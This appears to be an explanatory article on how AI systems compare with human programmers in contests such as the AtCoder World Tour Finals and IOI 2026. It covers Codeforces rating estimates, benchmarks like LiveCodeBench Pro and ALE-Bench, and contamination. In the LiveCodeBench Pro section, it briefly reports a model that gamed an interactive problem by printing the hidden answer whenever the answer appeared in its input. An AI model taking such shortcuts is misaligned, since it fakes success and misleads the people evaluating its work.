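At the award ceremony, AtCoder gave OpenAI "humanity surrenders" awards for both divisions. Understanding AI concluded that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning a programming competition against the top models. Minaiev's account of the previous six months makes that plausible. The match itself is weaker evidence, since it was a single contest of five tasks and the outcome was still open after two hours. OpenAI sponsored the event, but this could hardly have affected the scores because every program was scored on the same hidden tests. This is the clearest case of a system passing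 the best contestant among contests with a fixed set of problems, because the human field was the strongest and the organisers supervised the match.

### IOI 2026

The next month, 375 school students from 92 countries and territories competed at IOI 2026 in Tashkent. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics with 3 golds* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen, a student at Nanjing Foreign Language School, won with 498.27 points after a disappointing first day. The Decoder had named the event as OpenAI's likely next target, but the documented AI attempt was NVIDIA's unofficial live run. It scored 535.4 points, 37 more than Xu, which would have placed it first.

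Ginsburg reports that the system used the same submission platform as the contestants and, like the contestants, could submit only once a minute. The IOI did not supervise the attempt, so the result is less well established than the AtCoder one. However, NVIDIA has described its methods in far more detail than OpenAI has, and it plans to release the model.

In each of the first four rounds of submissions, NVIDIA's system wrote 200 programs per problem and submitted the ten that differed most from one another. It varied them because the judge's feedback on ten programs built on the same mistaken idea would be of little use. In the last round, feedback could no longer guide later submissions, so the system wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on 100 test inputs of its own, ranked them with a scoring script that the model had written, and submitted the top ten.

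NVIDIA trained its model to reproduce worked solutions that a stronger model had written for 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and programming websites. For the live run, the stronger model was GLM 5.2, which scored 66.0% of the available points on the IOI 2025 problems with a single attempt, while NVIDIA's model reached 59.4% after training. NVIDIA's complete system, which made many attempts and used feedback, still outscored every human contestant.

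NVIDIA compared the two kinds of training on the smaller model. Learning from worked solutions raised its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests then added only 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 21.7% to 24.9%. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and received one verdict at the end, which gives training very little information about which steps mattered.

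The imitated solutions came from another model, so this doesn't mean that a model trained purely to imitate people beat the best contestant. NVIDIA's larger model also started from what Ginsburg calls an RLVR-teacher checkpoint. RLVR usually stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so such rewards had probably shaped the model before its contest training, which used none.

The system's rank against people depended heavily on that year's problems. On average, NVIDIA's standard version finished 89 points behind the winner on the IOI 2025 problems and 23 points ahead of the winner, Xu, on the 2026 problems, though the model may have differed between the two tests. Its average rose by 20 points, while the winner's score fell by 93. OpenAI's score of 533.29 earned only sixth place in 2025, but almost the same score would have won in 2026.

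The Swiss team's diary suggests why people found the 2026 paper harder. The second day was much more difficult than the first, with two interactive tasks, one output-only task and no ordinary ones. On the output-only task, a fairly simple method could score about 80 points, but a small error in one class of cases cut that to about 40 and was tedious to fix. A student with five hours for three problems can easily run out of time on such a fix, while a system that writes hundreds of programs for each problem loses much less when one is slightly wrong.

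The later tests by Vals AI suggest that the 2026 result did not depend on NVIDIA's elaborate procedure. On the 2026 problems, six models outscored the human winner, Xu, who earned 83% of the maximum. Three of them solved every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 85.17%, or 511 points, with a single program per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol must have scored at least 90%, given its average of 96.89% over the three years. Vals AI ran these tests after the contest, so they are not contest entries.

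## Codeforces ratings and what they say about rank

A placing depends on who else entered and which problems the organisers chose. NVIDIA's system finished well behind the human winner on the IOI 2025 problems and ahead of the winner on the 2026 problems. A rating evens out such differences by combining many placings into one number. AI companies often use Codeforces ratings to compare their models with people, but most of the ratings they publish are estimates because the models never entered the contests.

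### From placings to a rating

Codeforces ratings work much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If two entrants have ratings *A* and *B*, the probability that the first finishes ahead of the second is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Two contestants with equal Codeforces ratings each have a 1/2 chance of finishing ahead of the other, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's o3 has an estimated rating of 2724. A person rated 3500 is 776 points higher, so the odds against o3 are 10^(776/400), or about 87 to 1, and o3 would be expected to finish ahead about 1.1% of the time.

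MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, explained in a 2010 blog post how the site updates ratings after a contest. It first calculates each entrant's expected place, which is 1 plus the sum of that entrant's chances of finishing behind each of the others. For example, someone rated 2724 who faces people rated 3500, 2924, 2724 and 2324 has a 99%, 76%, 50% and 9% chance of finishing behind them, respectively, so the expected place is about 3.3 out of five. Finishing second would raise the person's rating and finishing fourth would lower it, and the change is larger the further the result is from the expected place. The original version also scaled the changes to keep the sum of everyone's ratings the same. Codeforces has since changed some details, and commenters on the post note that new accounts now get extra points in their first six contests.

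Only the order of finish counts. An entrant who wins by 4,000 points gains no more than one who wins by a single point.

### Replaying old contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains in detail how to estimate a rating without entering a contest. OpenAI replayed twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024 that were open to Codeforces' stronger division. All took place after o3's training data cutoff, and OpenAI also searched for signs that o3 had already seen the problems. OpenAI left out one contest because an interactive problem was inconvenient to grade.

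OpenAI generated 1,162 attempts at each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. It allowed ten submissions per problem, ran them on the full test set, and counted the problem as solved if any passed. The ranking made a large difference on some problems. On one, only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were correct, so ten random choices would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the first program submitted passed.

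OpenAI gave o3 the median human score for each problem it solved, rather than timing the model, and used the total to place it in the original standings. It then estimated o3's rating as the one that made these places most probable, given the human participants' ratings. For example, if a model finished ahead of someone rated 2400 and behind someone rated 3000, with no other entrants, the best estimate would be 2700. OpenAI averaged the results so that contests with many participants did not dominate, and it checked that the method recovered the known ratings of human participants.

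o3's estimated Codeforces rating was 2724, in the 99.8th percentile and among the top 200 active participants. The best human contestants still solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, well ahead of o3.

o3's results were more uneven than this single rating suggests. Codeforces also rates each problem, so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. By the formula above, someone rated 2724 should solve a problem rated 2000 more than 98% of the time and one rated 3300 about 3.5% of the time. In a March 2024 contest, o3 failed a problem rated 2000, with only one correct solution in 1,162 attempts. In a June contest, it solved one rated 3300.

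### The published ratings

Codeforces users were sceptical of the early figures, and some were relieved by them. hxu10 (2023) noted that GPT-4 had a rating of only 392 and proudly described competitive programming as one of the hardest obstacles it would face. According to a post by sberens, by September 2024 OpenAI had given its older model GPT-4o a rating of 808 and o1-ioi, its IOI system, 1807. When the company first announced o3's rating of 2727, raoxj complained that there was very little public information on how to interpret it. The February 2025 paper supplied most of that information.

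Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think followed a year later. According to dhuamanilu (2026), Google gave it a rating of 3455 without tools. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) equates that rating with eighth place among human contestants. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on Codeforces Rating* lists the earlier Gemini 3 Pro at 2708.

DeepSeek's model card compares three models from spring 2026, and ForkLog reports that the strongest of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would have ranked 23rd among active programmers. The highest rating any laboratory has published appears to be 3471, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The table compares this rating with those of the top users listed beside the forum post *Deepseek Threat?* on 18 May 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published a Codeforces rating for GPT-6 Astra.

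| Date | Model | Estimated rating | People rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 | More than 95% |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | 89% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | 38% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | 11% |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi, before OpenAI added its selection procedure | 1807 | 7% |
| February 2025 | o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 2% |
| February 2025 | o3 | 2724 | About 174 people |
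| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2708 | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 7 people |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3052 | At least 22 people |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3168 | At least 22 people |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206 | 22 people |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3471 | 5 people, on the May list |

In two years, these estimates rose from below most Codeforces users to just below the top five. None reaches the 3792 rating of Benq, who was first on the May list. By the formula, a model rated 3471 would finish ahead of Benq about 14% of the time. The number of people ahead of a model also changes as people's ratings change. Li and colleagues reported seven people ahead of Deep Think, but the May list has only six.

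The figures come from different procedures, so small gaps between them mean little. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Deep Think had one attempt at each of 222 problems rated above 1500, taken from all contests between April and October 2025. The document doesn't explain how Google turned the answers into a rating. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method closer to OpenAI's. DeepSeek used 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests, converted the model's score in each contest into a place and then a rating, and averaged the 14 ratings. Even figures from one company can be hard to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 3206 in the April model card and 3348 in the September paper, and it is unclear whether the model or the test changed.

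### LiveCodeBench Pro

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested claims that models had overtaken elite programmers. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests up to April 2025, each one as it appeared, before anyone could post a solution online. Medallists from international olympiads labelled the skills each problem requires and examined line by line 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings.

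The benchmark estimates a model's rating from individual problems instead of contest places. It uses the Elo formula, with a rating for each problem, to find the model rating that best explains which problems the model solved and which it failed. An initial assumption about likely ratings keeps the estimate from becoming extreme. Unlike a plain success rate, this method accounts for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers and only 37% of those that use a data structure called a segment tree. But the segment tree problems were much harder, so its rating was 2495 on those and 1923 on the two pointers problems.

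Each model got one attempt per problem, without tools. The best, o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1992 and DeepSeek R1 was rated 1442. No model solved any problem rated above 3000.

Models did best on problems that contestants can solve with known techniques, and worst on problems that require spotting something new. For example, one problem of the second kind is a game on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two adjacent cells white, at least one of them red, then Bob does the same with at least one blue cell, and the first player who can't move loses. The program is short once a contestant notices that whoever starts with more cells of their own colour wins, which leaves only the case of equal numbers to work out. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on game theory and other problems that depend heavily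 on such observations.

o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than human contestants did, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the sample tests printed in the problem statement far more often, though it could not run its programs first. On one interactive problem, a stronger setting of the model wrote a program that checked whether the input contained the hidden answer and, if so, printed it.

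Zheng and colleagues concluded that a significant gap to human grandmasters remained. That was fair in June 2025, but the gap has since narrowed. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A contestant rated 2887 would solve a problem rated 3000 about a third of the time, so a score of zero on the hard problems would now be surprising. The two Gemini models score lower on this list than in the table above, by 269 and 165 points respectively.

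### How the conditions move a rating

Part of that difference probably comes from the number of attempts. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini, at a medium setting, ten attempts at each problem instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools, which let a model test its own programs, but this is a conjecture because they did not run the same test with tools.

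A model's rating also depends on how its speed is counted. Some companies' reports assume that a model types its answers instantly, which Zheng and colleagues estimate adds 200 to 300 points. OpenAI's use of median human scores removes most of this advantage, and the company says that counting o3's real speed on a large enough cluster would have produced a higher rating. Both choices are defensible, since the median shows how well the model solves problems and real speed would matter in an actual contest.

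A developer's own tests may also pass programs that the official tests reject. Li and colleagues submitted solutions to 50 Codeforces problems that had passed their basic generated tests, and Codeforces accepted only 42. After they added test inputs designed to break the programs, it accepted 48. If a model seems to solve half of the problems at some level but 16% of those solutions are wrong, its true success rate is 42%, which lowers its rating by about 56 points. OpenAI avoided most of this problem by using the complete official tests and submitting solutions to the hardest problems to Codeforces by hand.

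A bigger concern is that models may have seen the problems in training. OpenAI chose contests held after its training cutoff. Google's contests were four to ten months old when it published Deep Think's results, and its evaluation document describes no check for Codeforces problems in the training data.

Even without a leak, a model's rating on old contests can overestimate how well it would do in the next one. Zheng and colleagues found that ratings dropped sharply on the most recent contests they tested, with o4-mini-high falling from above 2300 to about 1900. They suspect that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that models handle badly, so that contestants who cheat with AI would gain less. Gradual changes in the style of contests could have the same effect.

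Live entries would settle most of these questions, but Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and removes accounts suspected of using it. Li and colleagues entered anyway in March 2026, under ordinary user names, and claim first place in three rounds. Two of these were Division 2 rounds, aimed at lower-rated participants. They also held back their full set of solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished, because top accounts come under closer scrutiny. The third round was open to everyone and is much better evidence, but three results are little to base a rating on.

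### A rating above every human's

A rating above every human's does not imply that a model would win most contests. Suppose a company announced a rating of 3800, slightly above Benq's. The formula would give the model a better than even chance of beating any single person, though only 51% against Benq. But if all ten people on the May list entered, about 1.9 of them would be expected to finish ahead of the model, so its average place would be close to third.

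The estimate would be rough, because so few people are rated near the top. A system rated 3500 should finish ahead of someone rated 2000 about 99.98% of the time, and a system rated 3700 about 99.99% of the time, so even thousands of such comparisons hardly distinguish the two systems. The useful evidence comes from a handful of top contestants, who don't all enter every contest. If a system finishes ahead of a person rated 3500 in 7 contests out of 14, that comparison alone gives it a rating of 3500. If it does so in 10 out of 14, the rating is 3659, but a system evenly matched with that person would finish ahead in at least 10 of 14 contests about 9% of the time. On the May list, five people are rated above 3500, and only Benq is rated above 3659.

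The method fails for a system that always wins, because nobody finishes ahead of it and the rating that best explains this is infinitely high. Researchers need a convention to get a finite number. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a programming system and gives its rating procedure in full, uses the rating at which the expected number of people ahead equals the system's place. A winner thus gets the rating at which one person would finish ahead on average. That rating is 3200 if 1,000 people rated 2000 take part, and 3320 if 2,000 such people do. A winner's rating therefore reflects the number of contestants as much as the strength of the system.

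A rating well above 3792, from new contests with the official tests and a stated number of attempts, would still be strong evidence that a system outperforms the best contestants at this kind of problem. It would not show how the system compares with people who have the same computing resources, or whether it is better at every type of problem. For example, o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2116 but about 1500 on interactive problems. Like other contest results, the rating would also not show how well the system does on unsolved problems.

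## Optimisation contests with no maximum score

In heuristic contests, a formula scores every valid answer, and a better answer always earns more. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so the setters have none that entrants could match for full marks.

As in other programming contests, a judge runs each program on hidden inputs. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gives typical time limits of 2 to 10 seconds per input. The entrant spends hours or days searching for a good program, which then has a few seconds to search for a good answer to each input.

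### A task with robots and walls

The task at the 2025 World Tour Finals, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, puts between 10 and 100 robots on a 30 by 30 grid and gives each one a destination. A command moves either one robot or a group of robots one cell in some direction. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot blocks it. Before the first move, the program may add walls anywhere and divide the robots into groups, but it cannot change either later. The goal is to minimise the number of commands plus 100 for every cell that separates a robot from its destination at the end.

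Suppose one robot has to go three cells to the right and another, in a different row, has to go five. Moving them separately takes eight commands. If they share a group, five commands move the second robot to its destination but move the first robot two cells too far. A wall just beyond the first robot's destination stops it there, so five commands are enough. With a hundred robots, though, a wall that helps one can obstruct many others. The program has two seconds to find a solution, and there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to place the walls alone.

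On each test input, AtCoder gives a billion points to the entrant whose plan has the lowest cost. Everyone else gets a billion times the lowest cost divided by their own. If the best plan has a cost of 200 and another has a cost of 250, the second earns 800 million. If a third entrant then submits a plan with a cost of 160, the first two scores fall to 800 million and 640 million, although those entrants' programs have not changed. No one can earn more than a billion points per test, but the best entrant's plan determines the cost needed to earn them. Two entrants tie on a test only if their plans are equally good.

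With no maximum score, a system can outscore every human contestant. It can also outscore the problem's setter, but winning does not guarantee that. According to the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, sometimes outscores the eventual top participant when he tests a problem beforehand.

### Simulated annealing

Many contestants use a method called simulated annealing. The program starts with any valid plan and makes a small random change, such as moving one wall or putting a robot into another group. If the new plan is cheaper, the program keeps it. If the new plan costs Δ more, the program still keeps it with probability

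e^(−Δ/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, falls gradually during the run. At a temperature of 10, the program accepts a change that adds three commands 74% of the time. At a temperature of 1 it accepts the same change 5% of the time, and at 0.1 practically never.

Accepting some worse plans early helps the program escape from a plan that no single small change can improve. Moving one wall may help only once a second wall has moved too, and a program that rejected every worse plan would reject the first move.

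The result depends heavily on how many changes the program can try. If the program takes 100 microseconds to score a new plan, it can try 20,000 changes in two seconds, but a cleverer calculation that takes 2 microseconds lets it try a million. Contestants therefore spend much of their effort speeding up the calculation and choosing which kinds of change to try. This work suits a system that can write and test hundreds of versions of a program.

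### ALE-Bench and ALE-Agent

Imajuku and colleagues, of Sakana AI, AtCoder and the University of Tokyo, turned 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests into a benchmark for AI systems. Their software reproduces contest conditions, so a system can read the task, test programs on sample inputs, look at pictures of the results, and submit a final program. The benchmark then places the program in the original standings and converts its rank into a "performance" number. This number is similar to a rating and usually falls between 0 and 3500, with people averaging 1260.

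No model reached the human average without a long period of refinement. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 1044. Given four hours to revise its program using test scores, the smaller o4-mini-high achieved an average performance of 1520, which put it in the top 22.3% of people. Its AtCoder rating would have been 2104, in the top 11.8%. Imajuku and colleagues consider the rating too flattering because AtCoder designed it to reward good results without punishing bad ones. People with similar ratings reached a performance of 1600 in 56.2% of contests, while the model did so in 32.5%, although it reached 2400 slightly more often.

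ALE-Agent is Sakana AI's own entrant. The 2025 version ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions that included expert advice on standard methods such as simulated annealing. It searched among programs by repeatedly taking the most promising one so far and having the model write several revisions at once, which kept alternatives available if the leading approach stopped improving. The table gives its average performance on ten of the problems.

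| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests (about 4 hours) | Long contests (1 to 2 weeks) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1121 | 1213 | $7.64 |
| With expert advice | 1448 | 1079 | $11.12 |
| With expert advice and the wider search | 2285 | 1474 | $100.33 |

Most of the gain came from the wider search, which generated about 1,000 programs per problem and cost about nine times as much as advice alone. The gain was far larger on short contests than on long ones. Imajuku and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised old contests. Performance did not change noticeably around each model's training cutoff, and a contest organiser found no copying in the 12 best programs from the four-hour test of the models.

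With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent also entered two live contests, where the tasks were new. It came 154th in the first and 21st in the second, held on 18 May 2025, each time against more than 1,000 people. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes how the agent climbed from 82nd to 21st place during the second contest. It replaced part of the score calculation with a quick approximation based on the Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events, and it widened the range of changes that its simulated annealing could make. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions. The agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit, and kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

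### The 2025 final

The robot problem was the only task in the ten-hour Heuristic final of July 2025, which OpenAI sponsored. Psyho (Przemysław Dębiak), a former OpenAI employee, beat the company's system. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for the system, a margin of about 9.5%. The system finished ahead of the other eleven human finalists.

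The final ranking used 2,000 test inputs, each worth up to 1 billion points, so a program with the best plan on every input would have earned 2 trillion. Psyho averaged 91% of the maximum per input and the system 83%, so his plans were not always the best, but on average they were closer to the best than the system's were. With 2,000 inputs, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to which inputs were chosen.

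The system led for most of the contest. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, briefly lost the lead, caught up, and fell behind Psyho again at the last moment. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) required entrants to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which limited how much they could learn by submitting many programs. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that all participants worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder, though that can hardly include the computers that ran OpenAI's model. The article describes the model as specially adapted and comparable to o3.

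o3 scored below the average person in ALE-Bench when it had no long period of refinement. A comparable model given ten hours came second to one of the world's best contestants. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but time and repeated testing seem to matter a great deal in this kind of contest.

Published explanations of Psyho's win are fairly general. According to Particle's short news summary, *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*, Iwata considered the model excellent at raw optimisation but behind people in creative heuristics. Iwata appears to have set the problem, so he is well placed to judge. In the Korean newspaper profile *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, 홍 (2026) credits an intuition that Psyho built over a long time by working on problems himself, failing and correcting his mistakes. Neither explanation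 identifies a technique that the model lacked. The robot task does leave room for a difference in heuristics, because the choice of groups and walls fixes an overall strategy before detailed optimisation begins.

### An unexpected algorithm at AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058

ALE-Agent won a regular AtCoder contest on 14 December 2025, ahead of 804 people. In the four-hour contest, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, entrants had to write a program that plans production over 500 steps. Some machines produce apples, others build those machines, and so on up several levels. The program decides which machines to upgrade and when.

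In a simplified example, one machine makes an apple at every step, and another builds one such machine at every step. Over ten steps, the first yields 10 apples. The second yields none at the first step, one at the second, two at the third and so on, for a total of 45. A program that always buys whatever produces the most apples at the moment would choose the first machine.

The organisers expected contestants to compare many overall investment plans with a quick method, then refine the promising ones with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent also built a plan first and refined it afterwards, but it did both steps differently. It built plans with a greedy method, which chooses the best-looking purchase at each step, and added a rule it called "virtual power". This rule values machines that are not yet working as if they already were, so the greedy method can invest in them early. The program tried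 the method with many different settings.

The second step probably contained the more important idea. In comments published by Sakana AI, Iwata explained that the main decision is which line of machines should receive the final investment and which should only support it. Ordinary annealing changes one purchase or swaps two, and can hardly switch from one line to another because every intermediate plan would be much worse. ALE-Agent's program could also remove a large part of a plan and rebuild it with the greedy method in a single change. Sakana AI's analysis found that these large changes contributed significantly to the score.

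During the four-hour contest, the agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. The total cost was about $1,300. The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place, then competed closely with yosupo, the eventual runner-up. About two and a half hours in, it took a lead that it kept to the end.

Sakana AI claims that the agent discovered a novel algorithm that outperformed the setters' intended solution. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), a Russian report, mostly repeats the company's account. The best outside evidence comes from two experts whom Sakana AI quotes. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models and was stunned by the result. He said that he had not anticipated the agent's annealing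 method, but judged that people were still better at the greedy part. Iwata agreed that the solution went beyond what Nochide had expected, but noted that yosupo had also used large changes.

The claim is therefore somewhat overstated. The agent's program beat every program that people submitted, and it used a method that the author had not foreseen. But the announcement gives no score for the intended method, and a human contestant reached the same main idea within the same four hours. The agent's advantage seems to have come from how it rebuilt the plans and how thoroughly it optimised the program.

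The 804 human contestants may also have had some help from generative AI. The page for AtCoder's next heuristic contest refers entrants to June 2025 rules that forbid some uses of it, which implies that they allow others.

### The 2026 final

At the World Tour Finals in July 2026, contestants had two days for the heuristic problem instead of ten hours. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to help people succeed. OpenAI's system still won, and in Psyho's words it "completely demolished human competitors".

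The South Korean data journalist 안 describes the task in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*. On a stage of 20 by 20 squares, a program places mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks to produce 100 different target brightnesses, such as 0.214 or 0.731. It can change the parts at most 200 times in total, so it needs a layout that can reach many brightnesses with few changes.

An idealised version shows why this is hard. Suppose splitters can supply beams of brightness 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and one change turns a beam on or off. Ten beams can match almost any target to within 0.0005, but moving between random targets changes about half of the beams each time, so 100 targets would take about 500 changes. Four beams would take about 200 changes, but the error can reach 0.03 or more. A good solution needs a better compromise between accuracy and the number of changes, and finding one depends on the overall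 design as well as on fine adjustment.

안 reports that OpenAI's score was close to the maximum of 50 billion and about seven times that of the best person, although a person briefly took the lead on the second day. If the contest used the 2025 formula, an entrant would score 50 billion by having the best answer on each of 50 test inputs. In 2025 the provisional test used 50 inputs and the final ranking used 2,000, so the reported scores may be provisional. Under the same formula, a score one-seventh as high means that the quantity being minimised was typically about seven times as large in the person's answers as in the system's.

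A ratio of seven may not represent much work on this kind of task. In the idealised version, each additional beam halves the error, so fewer than three more beams would make up the difference if a contestant could find a way to control them without extra changes. This fits Psyho's guess that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

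### One problem and a time limit

Each of these contests had only one problem. Thousands of test inputs show clearly which program is better on that problem, but not how the same entrants would do on another. ALE-Agent's record shows how much results can vary. CNews reports placings between 8th and 53rd before the agent's win, but this range omits its 154th place in spring 2025. After the win, Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 for the agent, which would rank 66th among active users. AtCoder's profile of montplusa, a 2026 finalist who came fifth in the 2025 final, gives a rating of 3134.

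OpenAI's two finals are also difficult to compare because the problem, the model and the time allowed all changed. The reported margin in 2026 was so large that slightly different inputs would hardly have reversed it. A different problem could have reversed it, but this is less likely because the organisers tried to choose one that suited people.

Short contests favour a system that can write many programs quickly, and in ALE-Bench, ALE-Agent did much better on short contests than on long ones. But the researchers limited all of its runs to four hours, even on problems for which people originally had one or two weeks. Its lower performance on those problems is therefore partly due to having less time, and does not establish that an AI system would gain less than a person from additional time.

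The 2026 final is better evidence on this point because people had much longer than in a four-hour contest and still lost by a wide margin. A two-day contest is also harder on a person than on a computer. Psyho described himself as "barely alive" after the ten-hour final in 2025. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second, but a system could work through the night if the rules allowed it.

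None of these contests measured what people could achieve with several weeks on the same problem. Imajuku and colleagues report that participants often beat a contest's best score when they keep working on the problem in AtCoder's official continuation. Researchers could run a similar test on the 2026 problem by keeping OpenAI's final program fixed and measuring how long people take to beat it on new inputs. If Psyho's guess is about right, the system was better than the best contestants at the end of two days, but some of them could have overtaken it within a week or two.

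## Existing solutions, problem setters and unsolved problems

On an open-ended task, an entrant can find a better answer than any the organisers have. This isn't possible in the Algorithm final, the ICPC or the olympiads, because the organisers already have complete solutions. A critic can therefore accept every result from these contests and still say that the models have only matched the problem setters, in less time.

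### Matching the setters

The critic is right that someone had already solved each problem and the contest added no new knowledge to mathematics or computer science. But the setters had a larger advantage than it seems, because they had no time limit. A setter who took three weeks to find a solution has not shown that they could find it in five hours.

A setter can also start from the answer, like the compiler of Yudkowsky's list of primes. A setter who knows an unusual technique can build a problem around it, but a contestant sees only the problem and has to work out which technique solves it. A contestant who finds the intended solution may therefore have done something the setter never had to do.

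An entrant must also usually solve problems written by several people. Suppose six people each write one problem of an olympiad paper, and each has a 60% chance of solving any of the other five under exam conditions. Even with full marks guaranteed on their own problem, each has only about an 8% chance of a perfect score, so a system that gets full marks has probably outperformed all six as contestants. This argument does not apply to the 2026 Algorithm final if one person wrote all five tasks, as the page for the parallel public contest suggests.

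Some solutions also differ from the setters'. ALE-Agent's program in the apple-machine contest used a method that the problem's author had not foreseen. In a contest with a maximum score, though, a new method of reaching a known answer earns no extra points, and judges rarely record which method an entrant used.

Research mathematics provides a closer test of the setter's standard. The First Proof project collects problems that arose in its contributors' own work and that they had solved with short, unpublished proofs. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the first ten had been open for years before the contributors solved them. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that seven of the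 ten problems received at least one passing grade. That total combines all four systems, so the best single system may have passed on fewer. Still, the setters were specialists working in their own fields with no time limit, and the models had no published proof to copy.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a test problem, its solution or a near copy of either is in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. A live contest with new problems rules out the simplest form, because the problems have not been released when the model is trained. Near copies are harder to exclude. A committee can unknowingly reuse an idea from an old regional contest, and a model trained on far more old contests than any committee member has read might recognise it.

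The usual way to measure contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose a model solves 80% of the old problems and 50% of equally hard new ones. If it has memorized a share *m* of the old problems and solves 50% of the rest, then *m* + 0.5(1 − *m*) = 0.8, so *m* is 60%.

The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much models remember of the IOI problems on the Vals AI board, where they averaged about 61% for 2024 and 53% for 2026. If memory explained the whole difference, the models would on average remember about 17% of the 2024 material. This assumes that the two years' problems were equally hard for models, which nobody has established. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in ratings that Zheng and colleagues found on the newest contests. Imajuku and colleagues found no such drop on AtCoder's heuristic problems.

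Holding back part of a test makes it possible to check whether access to the problems helps a model, without comparing tests from different years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes such a split in a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems with known answers. OpenAI, which funded the project, had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28 than on the 20. But GPT-5 Pro solved only eight of the 48 in two runs combined, so the comparison could detect only a large advantage.

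Contamination can't explain the best contest results, which came from live entries or from problems newer than the models' training data. It is still a good reason to discount high scores on older contest papers.

### Recombining known techniques

A milder objection is that, although the problems were new, the techniques were not. The organisers of most programming contests afterwards publish editorials explaining the intended solutions, and a model may have read thousands of them. Gemini's program for the reservoir problem, for instance, combined methods that strong contestants already know.

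Adamczewski and Bloom treat this as the far end of a range described by Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it has read. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that it is often hard to tell where a solution falls, and that a small change to an existing method, which everyone had missed, may solve a famous open problem.

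The objection that models rework existing solutions is probably true of most contest solutions, whoever writes them. Students prepare by studying old problems, and contests reward this because each task must be solvable in a few hours with known methods. The objection therefore doesn't favour human contestants over the models, but it does weaken the case for treating a contest win as a sign of invention, which contests hardly test. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only sharpens old ones raises a similar doubt. Problems believed to be unsolved are a better test, provided that nobody has in fact solved them.

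### Unsolved problems that turned out to be solved

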